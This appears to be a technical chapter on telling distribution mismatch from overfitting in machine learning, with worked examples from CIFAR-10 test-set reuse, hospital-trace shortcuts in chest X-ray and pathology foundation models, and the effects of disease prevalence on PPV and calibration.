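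A confidence interval shows whether the generalisation gap, the error from sampling a finite test set, could explain a drop in accuracy. For example, a widely used version of VGG had 93.0% accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new one, with an interval from 83.2% to 86.4%. The old accuracy is well above that interval, so chance can't explain the 8.1-point drop.

That leaves the adaptivity and distribution gaps, and the two scores do not determine how much each contributes. L(S) is 7.0% and L(S′) is about 15.1%, but nobody knows L(D), the error on fresh examples from the old distribution. If L(D) is 7%, mismatch accounts for the whole rise. If it is 15%, the model was tuned to the old test set and never had 93% accuracy on such pictures in general. The two scores are equally consistent with every value in between.

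Comparing older and newer models helps tell mismatch from overfitting, because newer models are the product of more years of tuning on the same test set. If their progress were mostly adaptation to that set, accuracy on a new test set would level off while accuracy on the old one kept rising. On CIFAR-10, an early network's accuracy fell from 88.5% on the old set to 77.5% on the new one, the VGG network's from 93.0% to 84.9%, and the best network's from 98.4% to 95.5%. From the early network to the best, accuracy rose by 18 points on the new set and 10 on the old. ImageNet showed the same pattern more weakly. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drops are mainly caused by a difference in distribution between the old and new test sets.

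The shrinking drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because near 100% accuracy, even a large relative increase in error lowers accuracy by only a few points. The early network's error roughly doubled on the new test set, while the best network's nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Stronger evidence against overfitting is that accuracy on the new test set kept rising.

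Even so, comparing models cannot detect adaptation that raises every model's old score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised all the models' scores by similar amounts and left their ranking nearly unchanged, so a plot of many models would not have revealed it. The increase was 0.2 points, far too little to account for a drop of 8.1. But Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings for each run, and researchers building on each other's results for a decade could adapt more to the test set.

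Another of Recht and colleagues' experiments directly tests whether years of tuning raised the old test score, although they ran it for a different purpose. They retrained the VGG network five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the original training images and training on the rest plus the old test images. Accuracy on the held-out fifths ranged from 93.5% to 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the old test set. If tuning had raised the old test score by several points, that score should have been clearly higher than the held-out scores.

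A benchmark's creators can make the adaptivity gap directly measurable. Recht and colleagues suggest collecting one large dataset, splitting it at random into two test sets, and keeping one hidden for several years. Because both sets come from the same distribution, any later difference between a model's scores on them, beyond chance, must come from adaptation to the public set.

Image classifiers and question-answering models have shown little overfitting to reused test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one reason: the models are so similar that testing many of them leaves less room for overfitting than testing the same number of dissimilar models would. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that large language models, by contrast, are often trained on text that includes public benchmarks and are large enough to memorise the answers. Such a model may therefore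 do worse on a new test set because it had memorised the old one, even when there is no distribution mismatch.

### Harder data or mismatched data

A development error above the training-development error does not prove that the training data are at fault, because the target data may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, trained on European fields and used on North American ones. Heads are harder to tell apart where wheat grows densely, so if the North American fields were denser, even a model trained entirely on North American photographs would do worse on them than the original model does on European fields.

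One check is to measure human error on both kinds of data. Suppose the cat detector misclassifies 1.5% of web pictures and 10% of user pictures, a gap of 8.5 points. If people make almost no mistakes on either, the gap can't be explained by user pictures being harder for people. If people misclassify 0.5% of web pictures and 7% of user pictures, the user pictures are 6.5 points harder even for them, which leaves about 2 points that mismatch might explain.

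Easier target data can hide mismatch in the same way. If a detector has 10% error on both the source and target pictures, but people have 8% error on the source and 1% on the target, the detector's equal error rates hide the mismatch. It is 2 points worse than people on the source and 9 points worse on the target.

People and models do not always find the same pictures hard. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the CIFAR-10 pictures that the largest number of models had misclassified, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one. The students were on average 0.8 percentage points more accurate on the new pictures, so the new set did not seem harder for people. However, 115 pictures are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

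The other check is to train a model on target data and see whether the error falls. Ideally, a team would train one model on source data and another on the same number of target examples, then test both on the same held-out target examples. Few teams have that much labelled target data. Koh and colleagues instead replaced part of the training set with target examples, keeping it about the same size, and tested on the remaining target examples.

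| Task | Accuracy, source data only | Accuracy, source and target data | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat heads, new regions | 49.6% | 63.3% | 13.7 |
| Satellite images, later years, worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% | 16.3 |
| Microscope images of cells, new laboratory batches | 29.9% | 39.8% | 9.9 |

The gaps come from mismatch, since the target examples in the test are equally hard for both models. On the cell images, the model trained only on source data was wrong 70.1% of the time, and including target data in training reduced this only to 60.2%, so most of the error would remain without the mismatch. The mixed training set may make the mismatch look somewhat smaller than it is, because the model has to fit both distributions at once.

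Since both models are tested on the same examples, the team should calculate the interval from the difference between their scores on each example. Miller shows that this narrows the interval when both models tend to fail on the same examples. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls by 29%.

If accuracy doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new CIFAR-10 pictures to the 50,000 training pictures and tested a VGG network on the rest of the new ones. Accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the extra pictures. They suggest that the shift may be small or that the network may be unable to learn the new distribution. The 1,000 pictures, only 2% of the training set, may also have been too few. But adding a single slide from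 the fifth hospital in Camelyon17 raised accuracy there by 12 points, so a small amount of target data is sometimes enough to tell mismatch from overfitting.

### Errors that lead to the wrong diagnosis

A careless split of the training-development set can make overfitting look like mismatch. Suppose a hospital's model has 1% training error and 12% error at a second hospital. On a training-development set split by image, it has 2% error, which suggests one percentage point of variance and ten of mismatch. But the training and training-development sets contain scans of the same patients. When the team splits by patient instead, the training-development error is 11%, which suggests ten points of variance and one of mismatch. Relying on the first split, the team might have paid for data from the second hospital when more patients from the first would have helped nearly as much.

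If only a few examples overlap, a short calculation can estimate how much they affect the score. Recht and colleagues found that about 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures were near-duplicates of training pictures, and that models classified almost all of these correctly. Suppose a model has 93% accuracy overall and classifies all the duplicates correctly. If its accuracy on the other pictures is *a*, then 0.93 = 0.92*a* + 0.08, so *a* is about 92.4% and the duplicates raised the score by only 0.6 points. When there are several scans per patient, the only safe course is to split the data again by patient.

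A low training-development error can also be misleading when the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the website that supplied most of the cat pictures prints its logo on them, and the detector learns to recognise the logo. The detector also does well on training-development pictures from that website, because they carry the logo too. The problem appears only on user pictures, which have no logo, so a team without target data would miss it. With target data, the error rates would correctly indicate mismatch, but they would look the same if the cause were blur rather than the missing logo.

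Detectors of AI-written text can score well on data from their training source but worse on other data, and a shortcut may or may not be the cause. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that RoBERTa, a standard language model, matched or beat specialised detectors when the training and test texts came from the same benchmark. RoBERTa did worse on other benchmarks, where both the topics and the systems that wrote the texts could differ. Training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem.

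### Choosing the next step

More than one row of this table can apply at once, as with the detector that had errors of 10%, 11% and 20%.

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gap is smaller than its margin of error | Unknown | Label more examples, from new patients if the data are medical |
| Training error is far above the best achievable | Avoidable bias | Try a larger model or less regularisation; more data will help little |
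| Training-development error is far above training error | Variance | Add source data or regularisation |
| Training-development error is low, but its patients are also in the training set | Possibly hidden variance | Split by patient, retrain and measure again |
| Development error is far above training-development error, and training on target data lowers it | Mismatch | Find which difference matters, then collect or adjust training data to match |
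| Development error is far above training-development error, and both people and models trained on target data do badly | Harder target | Improve the images or labels, or lower the required accuracy |
| Test error is far above development error, and both sets come from the target | Overfitting to the development set | Get a larger or fresh development set |
| Every model does worse on a new test set, in much the same order | Probably a distribution gap | Compare how the two sets were collected; test on unused data from the old source if any exist |
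| All source errors are low, and there are no target data | Unknown | Label a sample from the target before using the model |

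## How hospital and scanner differences mislead medical models

A hospital's scanners, file processing and working habits leave traces in its images. If a disease is more common at one hospital than another, a model can use these traces to help predict the diagnosis. A model that relies on them does well on new patients from the same hospitals but may do much worse elsewhere.

### How a trace becomes a shortcut

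Two hospitals that X-ray the same person will produce slightly different files. Their scanners differ in noise and contrast, their software crops and compresses differently, and their radiographers put different metal letters in the corner to mark left and right. The hospitals also see different patients. One that X-rays mostly inpatients will find more pneumonia than one that X-rays mostly outpatients. When a team pools images from two such hospitals, anything in an image that identifies the hospital also predicts whether the image is labeled as pneumonia.

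Training favors any feature that lowers the model's average loss, even if the feature is unrelated to the disease. A hospital's trace may be easier to learn than the disease, because it looks much the same in thousands of images, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient. The trace is a shortcut if the model relies on it and it doesn't predict the label in the target data.

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 100 patients, of whom 34 have the disease at A and one has it at B. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at A a high score and every patient at B a low one. AUC is the chance that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half, so it depends on these pairs:

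| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Number of pairs | Order of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 34 × 99 = 3,366 | Right |
| A | A | 34 × 66 = 2,244 | Tie |
| B | B | 1 × 99 = 99 | Tie |
| B | A | 1 × 66 = 66 | Wrong |

AUC = (3,366 + ½ × 2,343) / 5,775 ≈ 0.79

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so the AUC there is 0.5, the same as guessing. A pooled AUC of 0.79 would look respectable in a publication, but the model could not help a doctor at A or B decide which patient is ill.

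Using only the patient's hospital also cuts the training loss by a quarter. A model that predicted the overall disease rate of 17.5% for every patient would have a cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, of 0.464. Predicting 34% for patients at hospital A and 1% for patients at hospital B lowers it to 0.349, without any information about the lungs.

If a model trained on images from hospitals A and B associates traces of A's scanner with disease, it can fail at a third hospital. A trace shared by all the images there shifts every score in the same direction and can't help rank the patients, so the AUC depends on what else the model has learned. If the images resemble A's, the model may also raise false alarms for many healthy patients. Collecting more images from A and B doesn't help, because it only reinforces the association.

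### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
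| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

They split the NIH and Mount Sinai patients into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, and kept all the Indiana images for external validation. The same type of neural network, trained on one or both of the first two collections, had these AUCs:

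| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the pooled set. That is higher than the 0.79 in the example above because the NIH supplied more than twice as many test images as Mount Sinai. In nearly three quarters of the pooled set's pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, so knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

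Most of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana comes from the inflated starting figure, rather than from the model failing at a new hospital. The model ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked patients within Mount Sinai, and better than either single-hospital model did. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Comparing models on the same test images gives a fairer measure of how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. On Mount Sinai's images, the NIH model scored 0.695, clearly below the 0.802 of Mount Sinai's own model. On the NIH images, the Mount Sinai model scored 0.717 and the NIH's own model 0.750, but the confidence intervals for these two scores overlap.

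Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal markers were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

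The problem can also occur when a model is trained on data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

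To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
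| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the pooled and external AUCs were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the pooled AUC rose by up to 0.16, which is strong evidence that unequal rates inflate a pooled score. The evidence that they also make the model worse at other hospitals is weaker. All four unequal groups had a lower AUC in Indiana than the balanced group, but Indiana had only 39 cases, and the confidence interval for even the lowest AUC, 0.641, overlaps the balanced group's.

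Part of the original difference in rates came from labelling. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two collections used stricter labels. A model that recognised Mount Sinai's X-rays was therefore predicting the effect of looser labelling as well as the hospital's disease rate.

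### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. This is the worst case for shortcuts, because a model can use any consistent difference between the sources to predict the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the approach to find out what such detectors learn.

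The first data set combined 408 positive X-rays, gathered from figures in publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, which was meant to be cleaner, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain and the same research team, although the negative ones came from a single hospital and an earlier period. Detectors trained on the first data set did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Detectors trained on the second also did much worse on the first.

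DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks had the same gap, so excess capacity was not the cause. Concept shift was another possibility, because images chosen for publication probably show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients with clear lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

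The researchers then mapped the pixels that most affected the detector's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. To check whether the markers mattered, they swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. Only the marker had changed in each image, so this is direct evidence of a shortcut, though from one pair of images.

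DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, which goes a little further than the evidence. The half lost between data sets may not all have come from shortcuts, because a detector that relies on real signs in the lungs can also do worse on images with unfamiliar processing. But some of the half that remained may have come from shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both data sets. If one sex has more COVID-19 in both data sets, a detector can use sex as a shortcut and still pass external validation.

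Later work suggests that careful curation reduces the risk. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 image collections. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Those three may still contain other shortcuts that the networks were not built to find.

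### Hospital traces in pathology foundation models

Much of the current work on hospital traces concerns microscope slides. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses, stain it with dyes of different strengths and scan it on different machines. Most teams now analyse the slides with a pathology foundation model, a network pretrained without diagnostic labels on many slides, sometimes millions. The model converts each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called features, and the team trains a small classifier on these features for its own task. Every classifier trained on the features can use any hospital trace that remains in them.

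de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models on 2,000 patches, which covered five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on the features named the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

They also measured whether patches with similar features tended to share a cancer type or a centre. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours, and calculated a robustness index:

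R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts include all patches. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the lowest index of the well-known models, at 0.74. Its features were also tested with a classifier that gives each patch the label of its nearest neighbours. When this classifier got a patch wrong, more than 95% of the neighbours responsible came from the same centre as the patch. About 20% would have if the features had contained no information about the centre.

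The ratio is hard to interpret, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1. The index also has a ceiling of about 4 in De Jong and colleagues' data, although they write that an ideal model would have an infinite index. Even if a model ignored the centre, about a quarter of the same-cancer neighbours would come from the same centre by chance.

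### PathoROB and its robustness index

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a larger benchmark, PathoROB. The journal version appeared in Nature Communications in June 2026. The benchmark's four data sets contain about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and cover 28 biological classes, such as tissue or cancer types.

PathoROB's robustness index leaves out the uninformative neighbours. A neighbour that matches the patch in both class and centre could be close for either reason, and one that matches in neither is no help. The index uses only the other two kinds:

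RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different centre, and OS is the number with a different class but the same centre, both summed over all patches. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 nearest neighbours: six tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from B. Then SO is 3, OS is 1, and this patch alone would give an index of 0.75. An index of 1 means that neighbours sharing only class or only centre with a patch always share its class, and 0 means that they always share its centre. These values are not comparable with the earlier ratios because the formula has changed.

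All 20 models tested had some weakness. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that classifiers could identify the centre from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled an obviously malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that had supplied mostly normal tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 models' indices ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. Models trained on images together with written reports also did well.

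Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined the index's weaknesses on the same data in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. To set the number of neighbours, k, PathoROB finds the value at which each model best predicts the class and takes the median over the models. For its lymph-node patches from two Dutch hospitals, k is 11. Most of these patches have so many close neighbours of the same class from the same hospital that none of the first 11 is informative. Only 10% to 46% of the patches, depending on the model, contribute to the index, so two models' scores can be based on different sets of patches.

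Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that gives every patch a score. They find the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compare the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) / (distance to OS + distance to SO)

The margin is positive when tissue of the same class from another hospital is closer than tissue of another class from the same hospital. These are their results for some of the models on the lymph-node patches:

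| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | PathoROB index | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.66 | 22.5% |
| DINOv2-B, trained on ordinary photographs | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.56 | 34.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 93.2% |
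| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100% | 0.01 | 99.3% |

A model's accuracy at recognising tissue is a poor predictor of its index. Hibou-L and CONCH recognise tumours equally well, but their indices are near opposite ends of the scale. DINOv2-B, which was never trained on pathology slides, has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models, although it is worse at recognising tumours. Even for Virchow2, the hospital matters at least as much as the tissue in about one patch in eight.

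Developers have begun to compete on robustness. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents its models as the most robust available. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) fine-tune existing models to raise their PathoROB scores. The contrastive fine-tuning paper also uses PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep, so its scores of 0.84 to 0.91 are development-set results.

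### Linking the diagnosis to the hospital

A trace of the hospital in the features becomes a shortcut only if a classifier uses it. Researchers test this by strengthening the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in the training set.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine foundation models on lymph-node slides from two hospitals. They used a series of training sets, each with 15,000 tumour and 15,000 normal patches, in which the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger. In the first, half of each hospital's patches were tumour. In the last, one hospital supplied all the tumour patches and the other all the normal ones. The test set always had the reverse of this last arrangement. Accuracy fell from above 90% with the first training set to between 20% and 50%, or lower, with the last. Adjusting the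 colours of all the slides to a common standard helped somewhat, but accuracy with the last training set stayed below chance.

Reversing the link between class and hospital in the test set shows the damage at its worst, because a classifier that used only the hospital would get every patch wrong. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used a milder test set in which class and hospital were unrelated, so the same classifier would get half right. They also predicted the diagnosis of whole slides, which is closer to clinical use than classifying single patches.

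They measured the link in the training set with Cramér's V, which is 0 when class and hospital are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

V = √( χ² / (M × min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

M is the number of training slides, |Y| the number of classes and |H| the number of hospitals. The sum runs over every combination of class and hospital. O is the number of slides with that combination, and E is the number expected if class and hospital were unrelated. Suppose two hospitals supply 100 slides each, with 75 malignant slides at one and 25 at the other. E is 50 for all four combinations, so χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V = √(50/200) = 0.5.

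Such values occur in practice. V is 0.43 in the example with disease rates of 34% and 1%, about 0.49 in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, and 1 in DeGrave and colleagues' first data set. But V was below 0.1 in the four slide collections that Carretero and colleagues used, before they strengthened the link by choosing which slides to train on.

The collections covered skin cancer, breast cancer in lymph nodes, two types of breast cancer and two types of lung cancer, each with two classes and two hospitals. Carretero and colleagues took features from six foundation models and used one of two small networks, ABMIL or TransMIL, to combine each slide's patches into one prediction. They trained at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, always with the same number of slides. At each level, they trained on ten random selections of slides in each of five cross-validation folds.

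Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell as V rose across the models and data sets. Most combinations deteriorated substantially. CONCH and KEEP, the two models trained on text as well as images, held up well at high V when distinguishing the two types of breast cancer. To summarise each curve, the researchers calculated the area under it, which they call AUCC:

AUCC = Σ ½ × [BACC(Vₜ) + BACC(Vₜ₋₁)] × (Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁)

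BACC is the balanced accuracy at a given level of V. Because V runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average balanced accuracy over the whole range. The table gives the mean AUCC over the four data sets, before and after a correction called ComBat.

| Model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
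| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| H-optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| KAIKO | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

The ranking roughly follows the strength of the hospital traces in the features. CONCH and KEEP had the weakest traces by two separate measures, and KAIKO and H-optimus-1 had the strongest. The choice of the small network mattered less. ABMIL scored higher than TransMIL for five of the six models, and its average over all six was 1.2 points higher.

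An AUCC does not show how much a model's performance dropped. A model that drops steadily from 90% to 50% and one that stays at 70% both score 70. On the lymph-node slides, KEEP with ABMIL scored 54.8, barely above guessing, but we can't tell from that score alone whether it relied on the hospital or generally failed to find small tumours. The breast cancer figures are also noisy, because that collection has only 39 slides of the rarer type.

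ComBat estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the features, then removes those effects while trying to keep biological differences. It lowered the AUCC in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, small network and data set and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on the lymph-node slides, by up to 7.8 points, but hurt in 11 of 12 on the two types of breast cancer, by up to 8.5 points.

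One likely reason is that when class and hospital are strongly linked, the data contains little information for separating hospital effects from disease effects, which this kind of correction needs. If all the malignant slides come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, the average difference between the hospitals is also the average difference between the classes. Removing the hospital difference then removes part of the disease signal, and no calculation on those slides alone can separate the two.

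### When a hospital trace does little harm

The experiments with linked training sets show what can go wrong, but some models cope well with real changes of laboratory and scanner. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish 14 soft-tissue tumours and similar conditions on slides from one British hospital. They tested the classifiers on other slides from that hospital, then on 813 slides, most of them stained at other hospitals. All the slides went through the same make of scanner.

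| Model | Mean accuracy over diagnoses, same hospital | Mean accuracy over diagnoses, many hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet50, not pretrained on pathology slides | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The best models lost 6 to 10 points, far less than the ordinary network ResNet50. Adding 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the training set clearly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5, Path Foundation and ResNet50. In a separate test, the researchers scanned the same slides on three makes of scanner, trained a classifier on each set of scans and tested all of them on scans from one make. TITAN and UNI-v2 remained accurate whichever scanner produced the training scans, while CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM did noticeably worse when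 the training and test scanners differed.

These results are consistent with those of Carretero and colleagues. The training set came from only one hospital, so the classifiers could not learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The losses must have come from unfamiliar staining, harder cases or other differences. UNI-v2's features formed separate clusters for the three scanners within each diagnosis, yet its classifier still worked. A model's ranking also depends on the test. CONCH was the most robust model when class and hospital were linked, but its later version was among the weaker foundation models here.

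A hospital's trace in the images is therefore mostly harmless when it is unrelated to the label in the training data. In Zech and colleagues' balanced groups, for example, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 on the external one. The trace also does less harm when a model's features separate the classes more strongly than the hospitals. The larger this margin was, the less accuracy models tended to lose as Grisi and colleagues strengthened the link between hospital and label. Across three data sets, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other hospitals.

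Stable accuracy or AUC can hide a problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study that compared identical slides on different scanners. AUC hardly changed, but the predicted probabilities shifted. If a hospital treats every patient above a fixed probability, changing the scanner could therefore change who gets treated.

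A trace of the hospital in an image carries legitimate information in one setting, where the model will only ever serve hospitals A and B and their disease rates stay at 34% and 1%. A patient at A is then more likely to be ill. It is still safer to give the model the hospital's name as an explicit input than to let it infer the hospital from the image, since the inference can fail when A buys a new scanner. The team should also report the AUC within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

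De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly remove a hospital trace afterwards, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, and the features that identify a hospital probably overlap with those that describe disease. If the trace stays in, the risk depends on the next task. The same foundation model may be safe for a team whose diagnoses are spread evenly across its hospitals but unsafe for a team that gets most of its cancer cases from one hospital, so each team has to check whether hospital and diagnosis are linked in its own training set.

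## When the patients, the disease rate or the labels differ

A model can fail at a new hospital that has the same scanners and software as the old one. The disease may be rarer there, the patients may be older or less severely ill, or the staff may use a different rule to record the diagnosis.

### The disease rate

Suppose a test detects 90% of the patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). At a hospital where 34% of patients have the disease, the test detects 306 of the 340 sick patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 66 of the 660 healthy ones. A positive result is therefore right in 306 of 372 cases, or 82%. At a hospital where 1% have the disease, the test detects 9 of the 10 sick patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so a positive result is right in 9 of 108 cases, or 8%.

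The share of positive results that are right is the positive predictive value, or PPV. With π for the disease rate (the prevalence), the calculation is:

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The two hospitals differ only by label shift, which changes some measures of performance and not others.

| Measure | 34% ill | 1% ill | Depends on the disease rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
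| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | No |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | No |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | Yes, unless sensitivity equals specificity |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 8% | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1, which combines PPV and sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.15 | Yes |

AUC doesn't depend on the rate either, since it only compares sick patients with healthy ones. Accuracy stays at 90% here only because the test makes the same proportion of mistakes in both classes. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, accuracy would fall from 85% to 80%. The accuracy of a useless model that calls everyone healthy would rise from 66% to 99%.

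The table can help someone investigating a failure. If the PPV has fallen but sensitivity and specificity are within their margins of error, a lower disease rate may be the whole explanation. If sensitivity or specificity has clearly changed, something else differs as well.

### Calibration and thresholds

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients have the disease. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should turn out to have it. Label shift makes a model miscalibrated, even though it doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A model trained where 34% of patients were ill will overestimate nearly everyone's risk where only 1% are ill.

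If the model was calibrated at the source and only the disease rate has changed, the correction is simple. Convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and then apply:

target odds = source odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)]

Moving from a disease rate of 34% to one of 1% multiplies the odds by 0.0196, so a patient whose risk the model puts at 50% has a true risk of 1.9%. If doctors want to investigate everyone whose true risk exceeds 10%, they should act on the uncorrected output only when it exceeds 85%. The correction requires the new disease rate, which a team can measure on a labelled random sample or, under some assumptions, estimate without labels.

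A quick test of calibration is to divide the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) describes a model for primary care that had an AUC of 0.84 at a Dutch teaching hospital and an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5. The model ranked the patients well but predicted only two thirds as many sepsis cases as occurred.

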